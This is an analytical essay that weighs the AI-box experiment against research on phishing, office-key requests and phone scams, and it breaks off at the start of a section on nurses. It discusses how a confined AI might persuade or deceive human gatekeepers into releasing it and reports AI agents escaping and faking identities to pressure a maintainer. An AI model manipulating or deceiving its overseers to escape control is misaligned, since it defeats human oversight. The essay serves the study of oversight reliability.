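# Social engineering, confidence schemes and cult recruitment as evidence about human gatekeepers

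## The AI-box experiment and the claim it was meant to support

A gatekeeper is a person who can grant or refuse something and ought to refuse it under stated conditions. Examples are a pharmacist who may hand over a drug only against a prescription and a help-desk worker who may reset a password only after checking who is calling. People often try to talk gatekeepers out of their rules, and several professions study how they do it. Security specialists study social engineering, which means getting access or information by manipulating people instead of breaking technical defences. Fraud investigators deal with confidence schemes, and sociologists of religion study how new religious movements (their neutral term for groups that critics call cults) win converts who had no intention of joining.

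Writers on artificial intelligence became interested in human gatekeepers through an old proposal for handling an AI that is more intelligent than any human and may not be safe. The proposal is to "box" the AI by running it on an isolated computer with a single text channel to a human overseer, who lets it out only after judging it harmless. The box is then about as secure as the overseer. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher at the Singularity Institute who was worried about such machines, tried to test how secure that is with a role-play called the AI-box experiment. Developers have since taken a different approach from boxing, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of OpenAI's agents onto the internet to May 2026. But people still decide which systems to release and which of their requests to approve,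 so the reliability of human overseers still matters.

### The dispute

Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 6 July, presents the dispute as a dialogue that he expected readers to recognise. One speaker proposes running the AI on sealed hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. The other replies that this might contain an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human intelligence, would talk its way out, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker answers that whatever the AI comes up with, "I can always just say no."

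Everyone in this dispute agrees that the gatekeeper can refuse, since that only requires typing "no". They disagree about whether the gatekeeper will keep wanting to. The proposer's only evidence on this point is being unable to think of an argument that would change the gatekeeper's mind. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that this is poor evidence, because people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them have only failed to find one so far, and one may still exist.

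Yudkowsky offered doubters a bet. He would play the AI in a private chat channel, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who could make any resolution beforehand, as firmly as he liked. If the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box, Yudkowsky would pay him a small sum. Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. People then offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars for three later games, of which he won one and lost two.

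Michael Wiik, a list member, called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fairly narrow answer in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. People kept telling him they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would convince them against their will, and he wanted to show that they were wrong.

### The rules and what they are for

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second game. He and his first two opponents, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He reports that he still followed the rules he later wrote for the AI player, and that he wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules in time. Later players have started from the written version.

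A single gatekeeper has sole power over the release and the social right to decide on it. Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI might find it easier to influence a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he wanted to test someone who, unlike a janitor, has the authority to let the AI out. The gatekeeper cannot pass the decision to a committee or talk to friends during the game, but may invent objections from imaginary friends and make the AI answer them.

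The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours, and may not turn away from the screen to listen to music or announce that the machine will be destroyed at its first plea for freedom. The gatekeeper also can't stall by demanding something the players can't act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here it is" and both carry on as if it were true; if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player skips ahead a week. The conversation can run longer than two hours if the gatekeeper is willing, and McFadzean stayed for about four, as Yudkowsky (2002) told the list two days after announcing the results.

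The gatekeeper must listen but may resist by any means, including logic, bad logic, flat refusal or stepping out of character. The gatekeeper also has the last word on what the rules mean. Wiik had worried that the AI player could cheat, starting with a false promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has to announce the release, so no cheating can succeed without the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent would itself be a result.

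The AI player may lie freely within the story but may not use anything from outside it, such as a bribe or a threat against the real person playing the gatekeeper. He wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Getting the gatekeeper to type the words of release in answer to another question does not count. Nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine or open a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit.

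Neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except its outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on 9 July that he did not want people to read the transcript and tell themselves it would not have convinced them. Outsiders who do not know what was said to the gatekeeper find it harder to assume they would have resisted.

These rules are lopsided for a game. When Anders Sandberg, another list member, proposed trying the scenario with his role-playing group, Yudkowsky (2002) asked him to label any results as role-playing, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. In the experiment, finding that the AI side had no chance would have been a legitimate answer to the question. Other evidence on the subject is worth treating the same way, counting gatekeepers who refuse as well as those who give way.

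### Three conclusions of different strength

Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves it to the reader whether that beats having none. Much depends on which conclusion the anecdotes have to carry. At least three are in circulation, and they come apart badly:

- Claim A: a persuader can talk round some people who have committed themselves to refusing.
- Claim B: a persuader can talk round most such people, in one conversation.
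- Claim C: a sufficiently able persuader can talk round almost any of them.

One genuine case is enough to establish Claim A and to answer the proposer in Yudkowsky's dialogue, who treats being unable to imagine a persuasive argument as a guarantee that none exists. If a person typing for a few hours can sometimes get a resolute opponent to give in, there is no such guarantee. Later players have added more cases. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the blogger datawitch describes starting out certain of winning against a housemate of roughly equal abilities, then typing the words that released the AI after about four exhausting hours.

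Hal Finney (2002), replying on the list on 8 July, admired the results but asked whether the gatekeepers had really been committed to keeping the AI in. They had said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and publish the exchange, so that everyone could see how strong the gatekeeper's resolve was before the persuasion started. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

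The three later games are ambiguous evidence about Finney's worry. The gatekeepers had real money to lose, and two of the three held out, as one would expect if the earlier players had given in because they had little at stake. But Yudkowsky says these later opponents did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail against them; they were curious, and he was tempted by the money. The stakes and the type of opponent changed together, and three games are far too few to separate their effects.

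The games are close to useless as evidence about claim B. Three wins in five is 60 per cent, but with so few games a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even that calculation treats the five gatekeepers as a random sample of committed people, when in fact they volunteered, and Yudkowsky wanted opponents who held one particular opinion for at least the early games.

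Experienced players tend to think claim B is false when the persuader is human. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, but still advises readers that gatekeepers should win by default and that exceptions are anomalies. In the comments, Tuxedage reported knowing of only a handful of AI wins among a great many games. Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper answer every message with "k" or browse other websites during the game, but Tuxedage forbade both as contrary to the spirit of the experiment. That may well be right, but it removed two of a gatekeeper's easiest defences, so the win as the AI is weaker evidence about people who are free to use them.

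Claim C is the one that matters for a superhuman AI, and no game between humans can test it directly. The argument for it is an extrapolation: if a clever person sometimes succeeds under heavy handicaps, a much cleverer machine with more time and more knowledge of its target should succeed far more often. This assumes that persuasive skill can go well beyond the human level, and there is now some evidence that it can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which a program randomly matched participants with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The extrapolation also assumes that resistance weakens gradually as the persuader's skill increases, which is much less certain. Participants in a persuasion study have no duty to keep their opinions. Among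 people who do have a duty, some might stop weighing arguments altogether once they recognise the request, and greater eloquence would then have no effect on them.

Claim C is also hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any refusal on a persuader who was not capable enough. Ordinary evidence can at most show whether more capable persuaders get further with the same kind of gatekeeper or whether their success levels off.

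### What evidence from real life has to include

One reader of datawitch's account asked whether prisoners and prison officers play the AI-box game a million times a day, with the prisoners losing almost every time. Such encounters provide much more experience to draw on than a few dozen chat sessions, but it must be used with some care because most records of persuasion leave out something essential.

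Finney's doubt about Russell and McFadzean, that perhaps they never much minded giving in, applies to anyone who gives in. The commitment therefore has to be explicit, meaning a rule, duty or resolution that the gatekeeper knew and accepted before the persuasion began. A hospital rule qualifies if the staff can recite it when asked, but not if it is in a handbook that nobody has opened. A rule the staff know is in one respect better than any commitment in the chat games, because a person can lose their job for breaking it.

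Releases also differ in what the gatekeeper believed was happening. In a knowing release, the gatekeeper understands what is being granted and decides to grant it. In a deceived release, the gatekeeper grants something because of a false belief about who is asking or what the act will do. A clerk who resets a password for a stranger, believing the stranger to be the account's owner, has made a deceived release, and may be as committed to the rule as ever. Only knowing release counts under Yudkowsky's rules. Deceived releases still matter to the security of a real AI, which could get out through either kind. In one test in 2026, an AI agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused, according to the UK AI Security Institute's account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity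 Challenges* (2026). But deceived releases are evidence about people's ability to detect a lie, while the proposer in the dialogue was boasting about the strength of his will.

The line between knowing release and deception is not always sharp. Since the AI player may lie, a gatekeeper can know that the words on the screen will free the AI and still hold false beliefs about what it will do next. Outside the game, people knowingly break rules for rewards that do not exist. In such mixed cases, it is best to record both that the person knew they were breaking the rule and that they were wrong about what would follow. A knowing release also need not reflect a lasting change of mind. When other readers later asked Tuxedage's opponent about the decision, the opponent no longer stood by it after some thought, and described having gone through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

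The same set of attempts can give different failure rates depending on whether one counts attempts, people or organisations. Suppose a fraudster phones each of a firm's 20 clerks five times, asking for a code that the clerks have promised never to give out. Six of the 100 calls succeed, with four clerks giving way once and one giving way twice. The per-attempt rate, the share of single attempts that succeed, is 6 per cent. The cumulative rate, the share of people who fail at least once over many attempts, is five in 20, or 25 per cent. If one counts cumulative failure by organisation, the firm has failed outright, since the fraudster needed the code only once.

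Claim B concerns the per-attempt rate. It implies that more than half of single conversations with committed gatekeepers end in release, and 6 per cent is far below that. The cumulative rate matters more for the safety of an actual box, because a confined AI could try again the next day or try the gatekeeper on the next shift, and small chances add up over repeated attempts.

Suppose a journalist hears about the fraud and interviews the five clerks who gave way. The article will describe six successful calls and none of the 94 failures, and its readers may well conclude that the caller was irresistible. This is selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases where persuasion succeeded, so that the number of failed attempts is unknown. Nearly all court files and books about famous swindles have this problem, and so do the AI-box games. Several people replied to datawitch that they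 had played gatekeeper and won, one of them "with ease", and one wondered how many such wins go unreported because nobody thinks they are worth writing up.

A single well-documented success can establish claim A, however many other attempts failed, provided that the gatekeeper was really committed and knowingly made the release. Claim B also requires data on the failures, so someone must have logged every attempt. The prison officers in the reader's question do not log the favours they refuse.

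## Simulated phishing at a Californian hospital system

Phishing is social engineering by deceptive message, such as an email that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or the personnel office and gets the reader to open a harmful link or type a password into a counterfeit page. Some employers test their staff by sending fake phishing emails with harmless links. Software records whether each recipient clicked.

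One of the best of these records comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns that the centre ran between January and October 2023, covering 19,789 full-time employees in medical, financial, technical and administrative jobs. To test whether anti-phishing training works, they measured how often employees fell for a single deceptive message and how many did so at least once across the eight campaigns. The second rate was much higher.

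### Ten emails and five groups

The medical centre took ten emails from the template library of Proofpoint, a security company. Each employee received one a month, in one of four sequences set at random at the start. The emails imitated "drive-by" attacks, in which just opening a web page installs harmful software. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

The random draw also put each employee into one of five groups of about 3,950 people, which differed only in what appeared after a click. The control group saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. The other four groups saw a notice that they had fallen for a simulation, followed by training. Depending on the group, the training was a fixed page of general tips, an interactive series of questions about a sample email, or a version of either one based on the email the employee had just clicked on.

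The success rate varied widely between emails. A false alert about a suspended Outlook account caught 1.82 per cent of its recipients, and a warning about a stolen password caught 1.85 per cent. A notice of a new vacation and sick-leave policy caught 30.80 per cent, a new dress code 27.65 per cent and a speeding ticket 18.60 per cent. The other five emails caught between 7 and 11 per cent. The account alerts may have caught few people because they look like the phishing that people have heard about. But the theme of an email is a poor guide to its success, since a notice about enrolling for staff benefits, also a workplace matter, caught only 7.62 per cent.

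### How little the training changed

Across the ten emails, the trained groups failed an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of failing by 9.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 14 per cent. The effect is probably real but small, and it was smallest for the emails that the most people failed, where training would have been most useful. For the stolen-password warning, the failure rate was 3.4 per cent in the control group and about 1.1 per cent in the trained groups. For the vacation notice, it was 31.0 per cent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 per cent in the trained groups.

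All employees also had to take a yearly security course, much of it about social engineering. Those who had finished it within the past month fell for the simulated phishing emails about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees marked only 24 per cent of sessions complete. People who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than people who had received one without finishing it, but this may only be because conscientious employees both finish their training and click on fewer links. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, employees who completed the fixed page should also fail less often, yet each additional fixed page an employee completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing. However, employees had to fail several tests before they could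 complete several pages, so this figure may reflect their existing tendency to fail more than any effect of the page.

Controlled studies elsewhere have been at least as discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) report a 15-month experiment, run from ETH Zurich, with 14,733 employees of a large company. Half of the employees were sent to a voluntary training page whenever they failed a simulated phishing test. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm and also found no useful benefit from training.

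Any effect of the training may come from the reminder it provides. Lain, Jost and colleagues later sent three test emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Among control-group employees who failed at least once, 7.9 per cent gave their login details all three times. The figure was 0.7 per cent with the training page and 1.5 per cent with the warning email, which contained no lesson on how to spot phishing. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat, and six weeks is too short to show how long either effect lasts.

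The best case for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a study that followed some 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group for a year. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January to about 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because the study had no untrained group for comparison, and in California the choice of email alone changed the failure rate by almost 30 points. About 70 per cent of the people who failed once did not fail again, which is less than the nearly 80 per cent expected by chance, given a failure rate of 5.1 per cent and about ten emails each.

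### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the first month at UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email. By the end of the eighth month, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

A simple formula shows how a modest per-attempt rate can grow into a large cumulative one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of resisting one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of resisting n attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of failing at least once is therefore:

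1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, for example, the cumulative chance passes one half at the seventh attempt.

Applying the formula to the medical centre requires average values of p and n. Ho and colleagues give the number of recipients and the failure rate for each email. Together these come to about 147,900 messages, or 7.5 per employee (n), and about 18,800 clicks, a mean rate of 12.7 per cent per message (p). The formula then gives 1 − 0.873^7.5, or roughly 64 per cent, eight points above the 56 per cent of employees who actually clicked. Using each email's own rate raises the prediction slightly, to about 65 per cent, so treating the emails as equally strong does not explain the gap.

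The mismatch more likely comes from the assumption that all employees are equally likely to click. If some people are much more prone to click than others, the same number of clicks comes from fewer people, and more of them click three or four times. The record shows this pattern. The table compares it with the formula's prediction and with a hypothetical staff in which half the people click on 5 per cent of emails and the other half on 20 per cent.

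| Employees who clicked | Predicted if all are alike | Predicted for the two halves | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| At least twice | 24% | 26% | 25.9% |
| At least three times | 6% | 9% | 9.8% |
| At least four times | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |

A fairly ordinary difference between people is enough to close most of the gap. Real employees do not divide neatly into two halves, though, and other mixtures would fit about as well.

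Bunching could also arise if clicking once made people more likely to click again. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate the two explanations using logs from a large university that sent 192,840 test emails to 19,341 staff and faculty between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on the previous email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not.

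In a statistical model that doesn't correct for stable differences between employees, the estimated effect of a previous click is 11.6 percentage points. When Hydari and colleagues corrected for those differences alone, the effect fell to 1.4 points, so they attribute 85 to 90 per cent of the apparent persistence to stable differences. Their main estimate, which also adjusts for each person's changing history of clicks and reports, is 7.1 points, only about 40 per cent below the uncorrected figure. They treat the two figures as bounds. Stable differences matter in either case, but the 85 to 90 per cent figure is not settled.

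On the main estimate, clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points when the next email shared none of the first one's persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and by about 11 points when it shared them all. An attacker would therefore do well to reuse an approach that has already worked on someone.

The earlier ETH Zurich experiment shows the same pattern at lower rates. Its participants each received eight messages and clicked on 5.67 per cent of them. The formula predicts that 37 per cent would click at least once, and 32.1 per cent did. Of all participants, 25.4 per cent went on to take at least one of what Lain and colleagues call dangerous actions, such as entering login details or enabling macros, the small programs that an attached document can run.

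Warning banners largely explain the lower click rate. Two thirds of the participants saw a banner on each test email saying that it looked suspicious, and they clicked on about 3.5 per cent of these emails. Those who saw no banner clicked on about 10 per cent, not far below the Californian rate. The banners thus reduced clicks far more than training did, although the experiment may overstate their effect, because only test emails carried the new banners and employees could learn that a banner meant a test.

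Differences between people also limit how far one can extrapolate. If all employees had the same 12.7 per cent chance of clicking on each attempt, 96 per cent of them would click at least once in 24 attempts. In the imaginary staff of two halves, 85 per cent would. If some employees never click, the curve levels off below 100 per cent, and eight emails are too few to identify those employees. The record therefore shows that many people who resist at first click after repeated attempts, but not that almost everyone eventually would.

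### What a click does and does not show

A click on a phishing email is a deceived release. The employee who opens the vacation notice believes that there is a new vacation policy and has not decided to let an intruder into the hospital's network. Nobody in the experiment had to be talked out of refusing, so the Californian results, even with thousands of clicks, do not establish claim A, that a persuader can change the minds of some people who have committed themselves to refusing.

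The commitment is also vaguer than the one in the chat games. On average, about 84 per cent of employees were up to date with the annual course when a test email arrived, so most had been told to watch for phishing. But staff open links all day for work, so a hospital cannot forbid them to open any. They are supposed to avoid malicious links, which only helps if they suspect that a particular link is malicious, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeeper knows from the first minute who is asking to get out.

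Employees who fall for phishing emails often hardly make a decision. After their six-week experiment with three test emails, Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the tests. Those who kept failing mostly knew the signs of a phishing email, and they blamed the volume of mail and the pressure to get through it. One described clicking "Next, next, next". One participant, however, reported opening two of the emails despite being completely sure they were bad. That is about as close as these studies come to a knowing release, and it happened where failing a test had few consequences.

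Each email was also a single fixed message, so the sender could not answer doubts or try another approach if the first failed, as a caller to a help desk can. A conversation gives a persuader more chances to succeed and the target more chances to notice something wrong, and the click rates do not show which matters more. The mean click rate of 12.7 per cent is well below the one half that claim B requires, but it cannot refute claim B, which is about conversations with people who know what they are being asked to release.

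An email that gets no click has not necessarily been refused, because the recipient may never have opened it. In the campaigns where the university in Hydari and colleagues' study tracked openings, recipients opened only 35 per cent of the messages. Reports to the security department are better evidence of refusal. In the ETH Zurich experiment, employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 test emails and clicked on 6,680, with a little overlap. They neither reported nor clicked on the great majority, and nobody knows how many of those they recognised as phishing.

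Clicks also overstate how often an attacker would get a password. In Lain and colleagues' first experiment, 73 per cent of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, but the company could not detect people who opened an attachment and closed it again, so the true share was lower. At the university, recipients clicked on 12.5 per cent of all emails and submitted login details in 3.0 per cent of cases where the campaign asked for them. In the six-week experiment, Lain and colleagues did not count a click as a failure, reasoning that people commonly look at a website before deciding whether to trust it. This is reasonable for a counterfeit login page but much less so for a drive-by attack, in which opening the page is enough to cause harm.

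### Why the organisation fails first

The fact that 44 per cent of employees never clicked does little to protect the medical centre, because an intruder may need only one employee to click and can email all of them on the same morning. The formula still applies, but n is now the number of recipients instead of the number of attempts on one person.

The medical centre sent the least effective email in the experiment, a false Outlook alert, to 4,931 people, and about 90 clicked. At that rate, the email would have a better than even chance of catching someone among 38 recipients and a 95 per cent chance among 164. An email of average effectiveness would need only 6 recipients for better than even odds and 23 for a 95 per cent chance. Stable differences between people slow the rise in the chance of a click when one person receives repeated emails, but not when each recipient is a new person,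 and a large staff will usually include some who click easily.

If training lowered the average email's success rate by 1.7 points, from 12.7 to 11 per cent, the attacker would need only three more recipients, 26 instead of 23, for a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls for it.

One advantage of a large staff is that anyone who recognises the attack can report it. In the first ETH Zurich experiment, about 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and between 30 and 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report the message, and at least one would very probably do so within five minutes. The security department could then remove the email from other inboxes, although somebody may have clicked before the first report.

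Adding gatekeepers therefore weakens a system if any one of them can let the intruder in, because each extra person is another chance of failure. It strengthens the system if a release needs several people to agree, or if one person's alarm can stop the release in time. The AI-box rules have a single gatekeeper, so they leave out both possibilities.

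## Strangers who asked university staff for their office keys

Employees can ignore a phishing email, but a visitor standing in their office expects an answer. Jan-Willem Bullée, a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, wanted to know how often people refuse. He and his colleagues had students ask university staff in person for their office keys, and had others phone staff and talk them through installing software. Their results cover every attempt, including the refusals.

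### Asking for the key

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 "offenders" to the offices of 118 employees. Following a script, each visitor described a problem, offered to solve it by taking the employee's electronic key to one of the building's activation units, and asked for the key. Half of the visitors also invoked authority. This made no significant difference, although a trial of 118 people could easily miss an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points.

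Beforehand, the researchers had picked about half of the employees at random and warned them about social engineering, with a leaflet and a small reminder. Of the unwarned employees, 62.5 per cent gave the stranger their key, compared with 37.0 per cent of the warned ones. According to a press release from the University of Twente, strangers who asked for an office key often received a whole set, including the keys to the employee's home and car.

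Accounts of these visits also give a figure of 59 per cent, which comes from a larger pool of 162 people. The thesis summary in the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) gives compliance rates of 58.62 per cent without a warning and 36.96 per cent with one. Those percentages fit 68 of 116 unwarned people and 17 of 46 warned people. If the 46 are the warned group from the trial, the trial also had 72 unwarned people, and 45 of them complied, which is exactly 62.5 per cent. The other 44 people in the pool would then all be unwarned, and 23 of them would have given up their keys.

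The pool therefore gives the better estimate of how often unwarned staff comply, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 50 to 67 per cent. The trial is better for measuring the effect of the warning, because the researchers chose at random who received it. The warning cut compliance by about 25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 43.

### A call about spam

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that imitated a common fraud, in which a caller claiming to work for Microsoft reports a fault on the victim's computer and sells a fix. One Monday during term, four undergraduates phoned 48 researchers. The caller said that a hidden program was making the researcher's computer send spam, that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and that three other people had the same problem fixed that morning. The caller also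 said the repair would take two or three minutes. It involved five instructions, and the researcher could stop at any of them: open a link to an untrusted website, enter the number on the back of their staff card, save a file, run it, and read a code back to the caller.

Some departments had received a warning one week before the calls and others two weeks before. The warning was an emailed leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The table gives the results, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the counts.

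| Warning | People | Installed the software | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 | 46% | 27–67% |
| One week before | 11 | 1 | 9% | 0–41% |
| Two weeks before | 11 | 6 | 55% | 23–83% |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that the warning worked after one week and had worn off after two, but groups of 11 people are weak evidence for this. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Using a chi-squared test, Bullée and colleagues get 3.1 per cent when they compare the one-week group with the unwarned group, and 2.2 per cent when they compare it with the two-week group. But that test is an approximation that becomes unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives 5.7 and 6.3 per cent on the same counts. If one more person in the one-week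 group had installed the software, both chi-squared results would also have been above 5 per cent.

The groups were also not fully random, because the researchers chose departments at random but then asked people after each call whether they remembered the warning, and counted anyone who did not as unwarned. People who overlook a leaflet may also be careless on the phone, and someone who has just run a stranger's program may not want to admit having read a warning against it. Either tendency would make the warning look more effective than it was. Similar recoding might explain why only 46 of the 118 people in the key trial seem to have counted as warned, although the researchers had meant to warn half. The 48 people also came from only nine research groups, so one unusually wary group could have produced much of the one-week result.

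Recoding cannot explain the two-week group's behavior, though, because its members all remembered the warning and still installed the software about as often as people who had not been warned.

The callers phoned 92 people in total for the thesis, and 40 per cent of the unwarned and 17.2 per cent of the warned installed the software. Together with the key trial, this makes it fairly likely that a recent warning helps. The claim that the benefit disappears within a fortnight is much less certain, because it is based on the two groups of 11.

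Some warnings don't work even at first. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked shoppers in a Dutch town for personal details. Of these shoppers, 79.1 per cent gave their email address and 43.5 per cent gave half the digits of their bank account number. Warning shoppers not to share this information did not reduce these rates and may have raised them.

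### What people expected of themselves

Bullée also reports a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. None of them expected to install software for an unknown caller, and 3 per cent expected to hand their office key to a stranger. At that rate, three or four of the 116 unwarned employees would have given up their keys, but about 68 did.

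The proposer in Yudkowsky's dialogue, who says "I can always just say no", makes the same kind of forecast as these respondents. Almost all of them made it about a much easier test, in which the persuader was a student with a memorised script. The employees who complied could also have said no. People's confidence that they will refuse therefore seems to be weak evidence that they will, at least when they have never been in the situation.

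Bullée attributes the gap to optimism bias, the tendency of people to think they are less likely than others to be targeted and better at resisting. The wording of the survey question may also have made the request sound suspect. Someone who reads about a "stranger" or a "cold call" probably imagines a suspicious person making a bare request, whereas the employees met somebody polite who had a reason for asking. If so, people may predict their reaction to the imagined scene quite well but imagine the wrong scene. The problem is worse for the proposer, who has to imagine a conversation with something much more intelligent than any human.

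The survey and the experiments involved different people, so nobody is on record as predicting a refusal and then complying. The University of Twente's press release refers to employees interviewed before the experiments, which makes them sound like the participants, but Bullée describes a separate survey of researchers. The respondents may have been more cautious than the staff the students approached, or may have said what they ought to do rather than what they would do. These differences could explain some of the gap between 3 and 59 per cent, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

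Other studies suggest that people predict their own behaviour poorly. CybSafe, a security company, summarises a phishing study that found no correlation between people's answers to a survey about imagined scenarios and their behaviour when sent real test emails. Nurses have also been much too optimistic about whether they would refuse a forbidden order.

### Whether the staff had undertaken to refuse

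The proposer might reply that these employees had never resolved to say no, which is largely true of the unwarned staff. The survey suggests that most academics would agree that strangers should not have their keys, but agreeing with a rule when someone mentions it is very different from having accepted it as a duty.

The warned staff come closer to an explicit commitment. People can follow the instruction "Verify all requests" without first spotting the fraud, whereas a hospital's advice to avoid malicious links requires them to recognise which links are malicious. All 22 warned researchers in the telephone experiment remembered the warning, and seven ran the program anyway. But they had made no promise to anyone, and they confirmed that they remembered the warning only when the caller asked afterwards, so it may not have crossed their minds during the call.

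*Stealing for science* (2012) describes an earlier experiment at Twente in which staff received more definite instructions. The researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff members, supposedly for a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptop chained to the desk, protect it with a password and lock the door whenever they left the room. Students then made 60 attempts to steal the laptops, and 30 succeeded. The success rate was 50 per cent per attempt and, if no laptop was stolen twice, 100 per cent cumulatively.

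Dimkov's experiment says little about how people keep a commitment under persuasion, because the students often persuaded someone other than the laptop's borrower. Some borrowers had forgotten to lock the door. In other cases, a cleaner or caretaker who had received none of Dimkov's instructions about the laptops was persuaded to open it. Some students said they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment. This can't happen in Yudkowsky's setup, which has only one gatekeeper, but in real buildings other people, such as caretakers, can also open the door.

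The employees who handed over their keys made deceived releases, since they believed a false story about why the visitor wanted the key. They were less deceived than someone who clicks on a counterfeit vacation notice, because they knew they were giving their key to a stranger, which the survey respondents said they would not do. But the visits do not establish claim A, that a persuader can change the minds of some people who have committed themselves to refusing. They also lend little support to claim B. More than half of the unwarned staff handed over their keys after a single short conversation, but 63 per cent of the warned staff in the key trial refused.

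### Spoken requests, emails and long arguments

Bullée also asked 593 employees for personal details in a phishing email. Of those who received a generic version, 19.3 per cent complied, compared with 28.9 per cent of those addressed by name. More people complied with the spoken requests, 40 per cent by phone and 59 per cent in person, but those requests were for different things, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to speech.

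Much of the difference may be because many staff never opened the email. When the university later sent its own test email to staff and students, only 43 per cent opened it, according to Computable, a Dutch technology publication. If the same share had opened Bullée's email, between 45 and 67 per cent of those who read it would have complied, which is close to the rates for the spoken requests. The two emails were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a visitor's main advantage might be that staff will at least hear the request.

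A visitor can also make refusal socially awkward and respond to doubts. The Twente experiments tested the effect of responding to doubts only weakly, because the students had to keep to a script. Researchers also have to be gentle with their subjects. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that deceiving employees can upset them, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. A criminal who could improvise and apply pressure might succeed more often than the students did.

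None of these encounters was much like the long arguments of the AI-box experiment. The students usually got what they wanted before the employee began to treat the request as a serious decision, and the script had no arguments to persuade someone who firmly refused. Yudkowsky faced an opponent who had already decided to refuse, and he had at least two hours to change that person's mind. That much time can also hurt the persuader, since a student who had to explain for two hours why he needed a colleague's office key might well have failed to get it.

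## Nurses given a forbidden order by telephone

Most of the university staff who handed over their office keys had never agreed to refuse such requests. Nurses are a better test, because hospitals have written rules about who may order a drug and how. In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which a caller asked nurses to break several of these rules at once, and 21 of 22 were about to do so when an observer stopped them. Eleven years later Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar call under different conditions, and only two of 18 nurses complied.

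### The order for Astroten

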